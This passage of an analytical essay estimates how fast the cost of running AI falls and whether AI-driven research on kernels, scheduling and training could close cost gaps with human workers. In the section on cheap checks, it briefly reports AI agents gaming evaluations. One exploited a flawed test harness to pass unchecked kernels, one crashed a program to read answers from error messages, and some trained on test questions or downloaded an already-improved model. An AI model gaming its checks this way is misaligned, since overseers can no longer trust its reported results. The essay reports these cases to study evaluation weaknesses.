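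At Luna's new output price of $1.20 per million tokens, $0.0004 buys at most about 330 tokens, or a few short paragraphs. A small model that needs so little reasoning to answer a graduate-level question may have become very efficient, or it may have learned to answer similar questions during training. OpenAI claims more broadly that Luna performs about as well as the leading models of a year earlier at 6% of the price per task. That would be a fall of about 17x in a year, but OpenAI chose the comparison and has an interest in the result.

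### Separating better technology from lower margins

Open-weight models help to separate falling computing costs from the effect of competition. Their developers publish the weights, so any company with enough chips can run the model and sell access, and competition should keep the price close to the cost of computing. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a fixed score fell by 4.6x a year for open-weight models on GPQA Diamond and 4.7x on the maths test. They attributed about 1.4x of this to cheaper chips and the rest to better models and software. Prices fell faster across all models, including those whose weights are secret, and they attributed the difference to competition.

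| Benchmark | Total yearly fall | Competition | Chips | Better models and software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3x | 1.2x | 1.4x | 3.2x |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7x | 2.5x | 1.4x | 3.3x |

The figures in the competition column may be too high. OpenAI's compute margin doubled during much of this period, which is hard to reconcile with competition forcing prices down. Companies that keep their weights secret may instead have improved their technology faster than open-weight developers. But OpenAI's margin covers subscriptions as well as token sales, so its margin on tokens alone could have fallen.

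The estimates also depend on method. In an earlier analysis of open-weight models, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues got about 3x to 4x a year when they adjusted for test scores statistically, but 12x when they grouped models by score and followed the cheapest in each group. The more recent figure of 3.2x has a 90% interval from 1.5x to 6.8x. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the same figure to model AI progress, but gives it only half the weight in a combined estimate because it is much lower than other measures of efficiency, even though running efficiency is the quantity of most interest.

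The best estimate seems to be that a company's own cost for a fixed level of ability has fallen about 4.6x a year, including the effect of cheaper chips. This estimate comes from prices that leave little room for margin cuts, and it is close to the lower end of Epoch AI's range.

### Is human-level work like a benchmark?

All these rates depend on test scores. A model whose training data included the test questions can score well without much reasoning, which makes ability look cheaper than it is. To check for this, Zhu tested nine of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. Six behaved differently for models released in different years, as they would if the questions had leaked into training data. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models, but it reduced the estimated annual fall in token prices from 53% to 30% under one method and from 59% to 32% under another.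 Under Zhu's main method, the estimate dropped from 40% to 29%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Emberson and Roodman found a similar sign that training for the tests may exaggerate the fall in cost. According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, some of their tests used randomised elements, which make such training harder, and costs fell faster on the tests without them. If the test with the slowest fall of the five is the most trustworthy, costs are falling by nearer 7x a year than 13x.

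The brittleness of distilled models adds to the doubt. Unlike a multiple-choice question, which takes one short answer, a research project takes hundreds of steps, and an error in one can spoil those that follow. If a cheap distilled model can't finish the project, the cost of the project hasn't fallen, even if the model scores well on tests.

No human-level system exists yet, so nobody can track the price of one. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported testing six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although those two had the highest scores on its index of AI ability. The price of reaching a given test score has been falling for years, but high scores haven't yet meant that a model can do the human-level work that the affordability gap is about.

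On harder tests, the cost can also stay flat for long periods. The cost of a given score on FrontierMath barely fell between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026. A yearly average doesn't show these flat periods, and a company that needs a 10x drop in cost could see no improvement for most of a year.

### How long the gaps would take to close

If cost falls by a constant factor each year, the time to close a gap is:

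*years = log(gap) ÷ log(yearly factor)*

The table applies this to the invented 10x gap with the researcher and the 100x gap with the office worker.

| Yearly fall | What it measures | Years to close 10x | Years to close 100x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7x | Token prices across the market (Zhu) | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| 3.2x | Open-weight models, without cheaper chips (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 4.6x | Open-weight models, with cheaper chips (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.5 | 3.0 |
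| 5x | Low end of the February 2026 range (Epoch AI) | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 10x | High end of the February 2026 range (Epoch AI) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 13x | Cheapest model on five tests (Epoch AI) | 0.9 | 1.8 |

If costs fell 5x a year, the hypothetical $5,000 hour would cost $1,000 after one year and $200 after two. If they fell 10x a year, it would cost $500 and then $50. At the estimated rates, a 10x cost gap would close in one to two years and a 100x gap in two to four. These ranges exclude Zhu's token prices, which don't account for the number of tokens used per task.

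The fall may be faster at first. Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of a given score fell by an average of 66% a quarter when a model first reached it, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. If human-level work followed the same pattern and the rate slowed steadily, the 10x gap would close in about seven months and the 100x gap in about 16. One possible explanation is that a company can charge extra for a new ability until others catch up. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that the two researchers find this plausible, but they didn't test it. If it is correct, part of the early fall is a shrinking profit margin, and the company's own cost falls more slowly.

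The fall in cost could also slow before the gap closes. Suppose the smallest model that can do human-level work costs $200 an hour to run. At 10x a year, the hypothetical system would reach that price in 1.4 years, when it would still cost four times as much as the office worker. If only better chips could lower the cost further, and their performance per dollar improved by 49% a year, closing the rest of the gap would take another 3.5 years. The full 100x gap would then take almost five years to close instead of two. The AI would become cheaper than the company's researchers, at $500 an hour, after only one year.

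These times assume that AI companies keep adding researchers and chips. Leading companies' staff and computing power both grew rapidly from 2023 to 2025, and the measured falls in cost resulted from this growth. The most recent falls also came with some help from AI, such as the kernels that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote. If companies stopped expanding before human-level AI arrived, the price would probably fall more slowly than it has since 2023.

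## What have AI systems already done to make AI cheaper to train and run?

By the summer of 2026, Google and OpenAI were both running software that their own AI models had made more efficient. OpenAI reported that the cost of running its models for customers fell by 20%, and Google reported that the training time for its main model fell by 1%. On one small practice task, an AI made the code about 52 times faster. In a public contest that people had worked on for two years, the best agents gained about 1%.

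Only lower running costs narrow the affordability gap directly. Cheaper training helps more slowly, by letting a company train a better or smaller model for the same money.

### Google's AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that improves programs by trial and error. Engineers supply a working program and a second program that scores new versions, for example by timing them. Language models suggest changes, the second program scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. A fast, cheap model suggests many changes, and a larger model suggests fewer, better ones.

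#### Data-centre scheduling

Google's scheduler, Borg, decides which machine runs each job. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job even if half of its processor is free, so that half goes to waste. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for ranking the machines, and found this one:

*score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)*

*c* is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and *m* is the share of its free memory. Borg favours the machine with the highest score. The sum of the last two terms is smallest when *c* and *m* are equal, so the rule favours machines on which the job would take equal shares of the free processor capacity and memory. A machine scores −2.4 if the job would take 20% of each, and −4.75 if it would take 10% of the free processor capacity and 40% of the free memory.

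Google tested the rule in a simulation of its data centres, using recent jobs that the search had not used. It then installed the rule everywhere, and later measurements matched the simulation. By May 2025 the rule had been in use for over a year. It recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, which includes computing for things other than AI. Letting an AI rewrite the rule was safe because the rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job.

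#### A training kernel

A kernel that multiplies large tables of numbers first splits them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the tables and on the chip, and engineers used to spend weeks or months working out rules for choosing it. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule. Tiling doesn't change the answer, so Google only had to measure the speed, which it did on its own AI chips, called TPUs. Google used half of a collection of real table shapes for the search and the other half for testing.

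The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' version, and the search took days. This cut the training time of Gemini, Google's main AI model, by only 1%. By Amdahl's law, that implies the kernel took up about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. Making every part of training 23% faster would cut training time by only 19%.

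#### An attention kernel and chip circuits

AlphaEvolve also achieved a speedup of up to 32.5% in a kernel for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others. The kernel is part of a model that Google runs at large scale, so the speedup could reduce running costs. AlphaEvolve edited low-level code that other software had already optimised. Google compared each new version with the original on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the final version was correct. Google didn't report putting the new kernel into service, or how much it would save on the whole model.

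AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a TPU. The chip's designers confirmed the change, and Google included it in an upcoming chip. Design software used at a later stage also found the same waste, so the chip would probably have been just as good without AlphaEvolve.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that Google's engineers regularly used the system to design TPUs. One of its circuits, which Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean called counterintuitive, went into the next generation of the chip. Google did not say how much power or chip area the circuit saved. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, work that had previously taken people months.

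Google now sells access to AlphaEvolve, and some customers report much larger gains. According to Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models after the system tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. Schrödinger, which makes software for drug discovery, made its models of molecules about four times faster to train and run. These customers' code was probably less efficient than Google's to begin with. The figures also come from sales material, which omits customers who gained nothing.

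### OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol

The largest reported saving in running cost is a 20% cut at OpenAI. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol, working through the company's coding agent Codex, rewrote the kernels that OpenAI uses to serve customers. It looked for calculations that the chips could do in advance, do in parallel or skip. OpenAI credits the cut to this rewriting and to other kernel improvements by the same model, but doesn't say how much came from each.

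Sol also improved its own draft model for speculative decoding. It designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size and structure, then started the training run and monitored it, stepping in when hardware failed or training became unstable. The new draft model made token generation over 15% more efficient. This work took more steps than rewriting a kernel, but each experiment still produced a number showing whether the new draft model was better.

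A third job was choosing batch sizes and other settings for each kind of request. The best choice depends on the length of prompts and answers and on how much stored context the chips can reuse. Engineers had relied on rules of thumb because there were too many combinations to test. Sol tested settings against records of real traffic. OpenAI gave no separate figure for the gain.

These figures come from a post promoting the model, and nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed them. The closest thing to outside evidence is the 20% cut in Terra's price, which may have had other causes. OpenAI also advertised that Sol had saved its researchers several weeks by helping to train a smaller model. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that OpenAI's 81-page safety report on the models doesn't mention this claim.

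### Kernels written by AI at other companies

Meta uses several kinds of AI chip, and engineers have to write kernels for each. Its system for automating this work, described in *KernelEvolve* (2025), writes many versions of a kernel, runs them on the chip and builds on the fastest. In one case it merged a matrix multiplication and a normalisation step so that more data could stay in fast on-chip memory. The merged kernel ran 1.5 to 2 times faster on workloads from Meta's live systems and was not slower in any setting tested. Development took hours instead of weeks. Meta measured these speeds itself. A kernel that runs twice as fast may also save only a few per cent of the total bill, as Google's did.

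In *CAKE* (2026), an AI agent started from a kernel in FlashInfer, an open-source library for running language models, and cut its running time by 18 to 23% on average across 35 typical input shapes. The researchers submitted the new code to the library, so outsiders can inspect it. For another kernel, they let the agent time the best existing version but not see its code, so it couldn't copy the design.

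The best-known failure came from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, which announced in February 2025 that its agent had written kernels 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. Other engineers found that some of the kernels were slower than the originals. The agent had exploited a flaw in the test program that let some kernels pass without a proper check of their answers. Sakana acknowledged the error and withdrew the claims. Later that year, its researchers published a paper on more robust tests. Newer benchmarks cite that paper, including *JAXBench* (2026), a test of AI-written kernels for TPUs.

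### Practice tasks in training

#### Anthropic's speed-up test

Anthropic gives each new model the same task before release. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

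Anthropic warns against reading the 52x result as a real-world training speed-up, because it depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. The comparison between models is more useful, since they all started from the same code. The comparison with a person is weaker, because Anthropic gives only the time a person needs to reach 4x and doesn't say whether a person could reach 52x or how long that would take.

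#### Karpathy's autoresearch

In an experiment called autoresearch, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave an AI agent one file of code that trains a small language model. The agent changes the file, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the change if the model scores better on text it wasn't trained on. According to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an overview on a personal website, about 20 of roughly 700 changes were kept. Together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by 11%, or about 0.6% per change on average.

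The improvements also worked on a model with twice as many layers, so they weren't specific to one small model. They could still fail on a model thousands of times larger.

#### METR's NanoGPT test

METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun started from much better code. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the contest's training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimates this took them about 1,650 hours of work. By April 2026, four recent records were credited to AI agents, according to an earlier note by METR (2026).

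METR's agents started from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds and had five days and 32 chips. Because timings vary from run to run, METR re-ran every claimed improvement at least 40 times. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared in the re-runs. Opus 4.8 ended with a real gain of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 with about 1%, roughly a second in each case.

Opus 4.8's best idea was to shorten the training schedule from 1,450 steps to 1,390 and give the last stage a larger share of them. GPT-5.5 studied its own timing logs and made the program load data faster, which the contest's maintainer liked best. But most of GPT-5.5's roughly 650 attempts were new combinations of the same few settings. The maintainer rejected some of the changes that had produced gains, including one that stopped training as soon as the model reached the target score.

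A $10,000 run by Opus 4.8 therefore did work that people would have done for about $3,750, at METR's estimate of $2,500 per 1%. Counting only the changes the maintainer would accept, that falls to about $2,250. The agents also used far more computing than people do. Most of their budget went on test runs, while each of the two contributors METR interviewed had spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records. One of them said the bottleneck was ideas, not compute.

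Differences in the starting code probably explain most of the gap between 52x in Anthropic's test and 1.5% in METR's. Early in the speedrun, when contributors were bringing in known techniques, a 1% gain cost about $200 of their time. METR couldn't simply start agents from an earlier record, because the models seemed to have learned about later records during training. Code that a leading AI company has tuned for years is probably closer to the March 2026 record than to Anthropic's practice task.

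### Why work with a cheap check comes first

In all of these cases, a program could decide whether a change was good. That matters because most changes fail, and somebody has to pay for testing the failures:

*cost per improvement = (cost of writing one attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ share of attempts that succeed*

In Karpathy's experiment, about one attempt in 35 succeeded. Each attempt took five minutes to check on one chip, so each success took about three hours of chip time, or $9 at $3 an hour. If a researcher who costs $500 an hour had to spend an hour judging each attempt instead, each success would cost $17,500 in checking alone and take up 35 hours of the researcher's time.

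An expensive AI's attempts can cost a lot even when checking them costs little. If human-level AI cost the hypothetical $5,000 an hour and each attempt took six minutes, the 35 attempts would cost $17,500. An AI company might pay that for a kernel it runs on a million chips, but only if the tests don't also need an hour of somebody's time.

A check that is easy to run is also useful in training. A developer can have a model practise on thousands of kernels and reward the fast ones. OpenAI attributes Sol's success partly to having trained the model to write and improve kernels. Nobody can yet train a model this way to write good research papers, because no program reliably recognises them.

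However, an agent can improve its score by exploiting the check, as Sakana's did. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an agent that had to solve a task by building a program, and made the program crash on purpose because the error messages revealed the answers. In another test, PostTrainBench, agents had to improve a small language model through further training. Some trained it on the test questions, and others downloaded a model that somebody had already improved. The best run still averaged only 23% of the human baseline, although agents beat human experts on the one part with a very clear measure of success.

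Engineers can reduce this problem by limiting what the AI may change. Google let AlphaEvolve change how a training kernel split up a multiplication but not the multiplication itself, so no version could give a wrong answer. OpenAI gave Sol more freedom to rewrite kernels and needed a separate tool to check their arithmetic.

Savings on running models are easier to check than savings on training them. A company can time a new serving kernel in seconds and compare its answers with those of the old one. A new training method may look good on a small model and fail on a large one, and METR notes that finding out can take millions of dollars of computing. In an Anthropic safety experiment, for example, agents looked for ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the gap between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers,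 while two researchers recovered 23% in about a week. But the agents' result didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. So AI will probably cut the cost of running models sooner than the cost of training the largest ones.

### Research without a cheap check

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research that no program could score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, an AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models take on, and the other concerned how to detect when new data no longer resembles the data a model was trained on. For each question, an agent running Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 for running the model, and chips for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

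The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed earlier work, fixed faults in rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

Both papers failed, scoring 2 (reject) and 1 (strong reject) on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents began with sensible ideas, close to the original authors', but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It ended up with a less interesting claim because it had tried its most ambitious idea first.

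A larger budget wouldn't have helped, since both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. They also sent drafts to AI reviewers, which identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of running the better experiment they needed. An agent that slows down a kernel can see this at once from a timing test and undo the change, but a bad review doesn't show which of a hundred earlier decisions was wrong.

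Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures. OpenAI credits the same model with cutting its serving cost by a fifth, so it can evidently do very useful work on a well-defined problem and still do poor work on an open one.

The test is small. Its graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own approaches to the same questions. The agents predate Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, and acknowledge that nobody knows how much progress at AI companies depends on research of this kind. Anthropic argues that little of it does, because big new ideas come years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If Anthropic is right, agents that can only optimise could still lower costs a lot. But even that ordinary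 work involves choosing which experiments to run, and the agents failed at this.

### How much of a 10x gap the production gains would close

The table separates gains in systems that companies rely on from gains on test tasks.

| Case | Reported gain | What became cheaper | In production? | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's scheduling rule | 0.7% of capacity recovered | All computing | Yes | Google DeepMind |
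| Google's training kernel | 1% less training time | Training | Yes | Google DeepMind |
| Google's attention kernel | Up to 32.5% faster kernel | Running | Not reported | Google DeepMind |
| OpenAI's serving kernels | 20% lower serving cost | Running | Yes | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's draft model | Over 15% more efficient token generation | Running | Yes | OpenAI |
| Meta's merged kernel | 1.5–2x faster kernel | One operation | Tested on live workloads | *KernelEvolve* |
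| FlashInfer kernel | 18–23% less kernel time | Running | Submitted to the library | *CAKE* |
| Anthropic's practice task | About 52x faster | Training a small model | No | Anthropic |
| Autoresearch | 11% less training time | Training a small model | No | *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* |
| NanoGPT speedrun | 1–1.5% less training time | Training a small model | No | METR |

If the company in the invented example made the same two gains as OpenAI, the 20% cut would lower the AI's hourly cost from $5,000 to $4,000. If the better draft model made all of the remaining work 15% more efficient, the cost would fall to about $3,480. Google's scheduling rule would save about another $24. The AI would then cost about 7 times as much as the $500-an-hour researcher, down from 10 times.

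That may be too generous, because a draft model speeds up only the writing of answers. If writing made up half of the remaining cost, the hour would cost about $3,740 and the gap would be 7.5x. If OpenAI's engineers would have found half of the savings (measured as a factor) without the AI, counting only the AI's share would raise the $3,480 estimate to about $4,170, a gap of 8.3x.

OpenAI's unpublished gain from load balancing could lower the cost further. If it were 1.4x, the maximum in the earlier example of unevenly busy machines, the three gains together would halve the cost to about $2,500, which would still leave a 5x gap.

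The gains from kernels and the draft model multiply to about 1.44x, so closing the 10x gap would take between six and seven rounds of the same size. If the cost of a fixed level of ability keeps falling about 4.6x a year, one round equals about three months of that decline. The decline already includes some savings found by AI, so adding the two together could count some savings twice.

Faster kernels alone can't supply all of those rounds, because well-used chips already run at a large share of their peak speed. Most of the rest would have to come from models that need fewer tokens or less computation for the same work. Tests can show whether a smaller model still answers questions well, but to find out whether it can still carry out long research projects, a company has to give it such projects and have people judge the results.

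## Could cheaper AI researchers speed up the work of making them cheaper?

Each cut in running costs lets a company run more AI researchers for the same money, and the extra researchers may find the next saving sooner. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that older technologies have had similar loops. For example, better computer chips run better chip-design software.

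Even if cheaper AI researchers help make AI cheaper still, diminishing returns can keep progress from speeding up. The argument for rapidly falling costs depends on self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up even if staff, chips and other outside inputs stay fixed.

### One turn of the loop

1. The company divides its budget for AI researchers by the yearly cost of a copy. In the invented example, $1 billion buys 100 copies at $10 million each, if a copy works 2,000 hours a year like a person. Call the number of copies *N*.
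2. The copies join the company's *H* human researchers, so total research labour is *H + N*. With 2,000 people, that is 2,100.
3. The research raises run-time efficiency, *A*.
4. A higher *A* makes each copy cheaper, so the same budget buys more copies. If *A* doubles, $1 billion buys 200.

In this example, the company has made AI twice as cheap to run, but its research labour has risen only from 2,100 to 2,200, or by less than 5%. For small changes, the rule is:

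*% rise in research labour = % rise in A × N ÷ (H + N)*

| Copies beside 2,000 people (invented) | Yearly cost at $10 million each | Rise in research labour from a 1% rise in *A* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1 billion | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | $10 billion | 0.33% |
| 10,000 | $100 billion | 0.83% |

The loop is therefore weak while AI is expensive. A company that keeps its budget at $1 billion can run 1,000 copies only after the cost has fallen tenfold, and by then the AI is as cheap as the company's own researchers. Most of that tenfold drop has to come from somewhere else, such as human researchers, better chips or a much larger budget for AI.

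Counting AI copies and human researchers together also assumes that one can replace the other. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects that, if so, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The objection is strongest for AI that is weaker than a good researcher, because adding copies may never make up for the missing skill.

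### When AI does all the research labour

Suppose the copies eventually do all the research labour while the number of chips stays fixed. Whether progress then speeds up depends on three numbers:

- **α** (alpha) is labour's weight against experiments. If α is 0.5, then 1% more labour raises research effort by 0.5%, with the chips for experiments unchanged.
- **λ** (lambda) is the return to added effort. If λ is 1, twice the effort produces improvements twice as fast. If researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is lower.
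- **β** (beta) measures diminishing returns. If β is 0.5, the same effort raises *A* half as fast once *A* has quadrupled.

Let *A* be 1 at the start, and let *g* be its growth rate at that moment. With labour also measured relative to its starting level:

*growth rate of A = g × labour^(αλ) × A^(−β)*

Because the chips are fixed and AI does all the work, labour rises in step with *A*. Putting *A* in place of labour gives:

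*growth rate of A = g × A^(−δ), where δ = β − αλ*

If δ (delta) is positive, diminishing returns outweigh the extra copies and progress slows. If δ is zero, the extra copies exactly make up for the harder problems, and costs keep falling at a constant rate. If δ is negative, progress speeds up with every improvement.

To close an affordability gap of *G*, the company has to raise *A* from 1 to *G*. At any point, a small rise *dA* takes *dA ÷ (g × A^(1−δ))* years. Adding up these small steps gives the total time:

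*t = (G^δ − 1) ÷ (δ × g)*

When δ is zero, the formula becomes *ln(G) ÷ g*, which is the constant-rate calculation. The table starts with cost falling fivefold a year, so *g* is ln 5, or about 1.61.

| δ | What happens to progress | Years to close 10x | Years to close 100x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Slows down | 2.7 | 11.2 |
| 0 | Stays constant | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| −0.5 | Speeds up | 0.85 | 1.1 |

The value of δ matters much more for the larger gap. It changes the time to close the 10x gap with the researcher by a factor of about three, and the time to close the 100x gap with the office worker by a factor of ten. If δ is 0.5, costs are falling by only about 15% a year when the 100x gap closes. If δ is −0.5, the last tenfold fall in cost takes about three months.

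The formula can't hold for long when δ is negative. At δ = −0.5, *A* becomes infinite after 1.24 years, which would make the AI free to run. That's impossible, because chips always need some time and electricity to do a calculation. Techniques also have limits, and a company would reach some of them well before a 100x saving.

### The years when people still do most of the work

The formula assumes AI already does all the research labour, but the first costly copies would work beside a much larger human staff. The next table includes that staff, fixed at 2,000, and also keeps the AI budget fixed. It uses values that favour the loop: research speed depends only on labour (α = 1), doubling the labour doubles the speed (λ = 1), and β is 0.5. In every row, costs start out falling at a rate of fivefold a year.

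| Copies at the start (invented) | Years to close 10x | Years to close 100x |
|---|---|---|
| None, people only | 2.7 | 11.2 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| AI does all the labour | 0.85 | 1.1 |

With 100 copies at the start, the feedback loop closes the 10x cost gap only about five months sooner than human researchers would alone. It helps far more with the 100x gap, because as the cost falls, the same budget comes to pay for thousands of copies. Even so, closing the 100x gap takes 5.4 years, compared with 2.9 years if the cost fell fivefold every year.

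The constant rate does better because it assumes growing staff and chips, which the table holds fixed to isolate the effect of the loop. A company that kept expanding would benefit from both the growth and the loop. It could also start further down the table by spending more, since ten times the budget buys as many copies as a tenfold fall in cost would. At the invented price, starting with 1,000 copies would cost $10 billion a year.

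### Estimates of the returns to research

Economists often combine λ and β into one number, the return to research, *r = λ ÷ β*. If doubling total research effort doubles efficiency, *r* is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, 2. Since δ equals *β × (1 − αr)*, costs fall faster and faster only if *αr* is greater than 1.

Researchers can't observe λ and β directly, so they usually estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This is roughly correct as long as efficiency grows steadily. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has needed ever more research effort, according to the studies that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

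Software for AI may have higher returns. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared how fast software was improving with how fast research effort was growing. They measured effort by the number of human researchers and took evidence about efficiency from several areas of AI and computer science. They found that software was probably improving faster than effort was growing, which puts *r* above 1. They also expected that companies could soon run far more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers, so AI would do nearly all the labour. On those assumptions the loop speeds up, and the first systems able to automate AI research might produce dramatically better ones within months.

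That argument is open to dispute on two points, the first of which is its data. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* agrees that estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models give a substantial chance that *r* is above 1. But it argues that these estimates rest on weak data and on models that may describe research badly, and that experiments would settle more than further estimates. A reader raised a similar objection to Davidson's later paper with Tom Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, pointing out that half the inputs to one estimate were guesses by five employees of AI companies. The reader worried that a formal model would make such guesses look like evidence.

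The second is α, the weight of labour in research effort. Counting only people as research effort treats α as 1, and Eth and Davidson discuss the shortage of chips for experiments separately, as an obstacle with possible workarounds. If α is only a half, *r* has to be above 2 before the loop speeds up.

Most of these estimates concern software in general, but the affordability gap depends on run-time efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better models and software cut prices for open-weight models by a factor of 3.2 a year, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort triples each year. Dividing ln 3.2 by ln 3 gives a rough estimate for *r* of 1.06. The 90% interval around the 3.2x figure gives a range of about 0.4 to 1.7.

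With *r* at 1.06, the cost would fall faster and faster only if α were above 0.94, meaning research would have to depend almost entirely on labour. At the top of the range for *r*, the threshold is 0.57. If α is 0.5 and λ is 1, the central estimate of *r* gives a δ of about 0.44, close to the slowest row of the closing times. Run-time savings alone therefore look more likely to slow down than to speed up, although the range allows for both.

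### Improvements that AI can't reach

All these models represent the state of research with one number, the level of efficiency. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, argue that it also matters which improvements remain. They compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but reaches only the lower branches, and humans to slower pickers who can reach the whole tree.

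Let *q* be the share of possible improvements within the agent's reach. Each worker's search effort is the money spent on it multiplied by how quickly it finds improvements per dollar. Then:

*share of improvements left = q × e^(−human search − agent search) + (1 − q) × e^(−human search)*

The first term covers the improvements that both people and agents can find, and the second covers those that only people can find. Suppose agents can find 40% of the improvements, human search is 0.5, and agent search is 2.

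| Search effort (invented) | Share of improvements left |
|---|---|
| People only | 61% |
| People and agents | 40% |
| People and twice as much agent search | 37% |
| Twice as much human search, and agents | 24% |

The agents are very useful at first, but doubling their budget then achieves almost nothing because they can't do most of the work that remains. People have to continue that work at their old pace. Costs drop once, then fall only as fast as people can reduce them. Costs drop again when a new generation of models can do more of the work.

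The work of agents up to the spring of 2026 fits this pattern fairly well. On AlgoTune, a test of speeding up programs, an agent achieved one of the largest gains, 142-fold, by replacing ordinary Python code with calls to a standard fast library. In the NanoGPT speedrun, two of the records credited to AI cut training time by about 1.2% and 0.9%, through similar substitutions and by combining two operations. By contrast, a person contributed Muon, a new method for updating a model's weights in training, which cut the time by 21%. Developers of much larger models have since adopted it.

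TTT-Discover, a method that lets a model keep learning while it works on a problem, is one exception. It made a kernel used in AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure program, more than 15% faster than the best human versions. The experts who set the task thought its strategy resembled the best human ones but was better executed.

Cunningham and Shetty estimate that, as of March 2026, an agent's work on well-studied algorithms is worth between a week and a month of a professional's time. They stress that if one agent is worth a week of a person's work, a second agent on the same problem isn't worth another week. If that also held for the first human-level AI, the number of copies, *N*, would overstate how much research a larger AI workforce does.

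This assumption may not hold. An AI that could find every kind of improvement a person can would have a *q* of 1, and the model would become the ordinary one in which copies and people are interchangeable. But a system could match professionals in most jobs and still miss the deepest ideas in AI research, so *q* could be below 1 even for human-level AI.

The loop can still sustain itself in this model if the improvements found by one generation help the next find enough further improvements. Suppose each new generation of agents cuts running cost once, and the first cut is 1.44x, equal to OpenAI's two published gains from GPT-5.6 Sol combined. If every later generation saves as much, seven generations close the 10x gap. Measuring savings in halvings of cost, five generations are enough if each saving is a fifth larger than the one before. If each is a fifth smaller, the total never exceeds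 about 6.2x, which is less than the 10x needed. Cunningham and Shetty offer the model as a proof of concept and don't estimate which of these cases is closest to the truth.

### Cheaper to run, cheaper to train, or better

A company's AI research can improve its AI workforce in three ways, and they form separate loops with different strengths and delays.

Improving **run-time efficiency** lets the company run more copies of the same AI researcher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compares this to population growth. The company can deploy many of these improvements within days.

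**Training efficiency** is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability. Raising it doesn't make an existing model cheaper to run, and it frees few chips. Final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024, so halving the computing they needed would have freed about 5% of the total. The company gains more if it spends the same computing on training a better model, or a smaller model that is just as good.

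A more able model may finish the same research in fewer hours, or take on tasks that people had to do before. If AI does only some of the tasks in a research project, adding copies speeds up those tasks, but the project still has to wait for people to do the rest.

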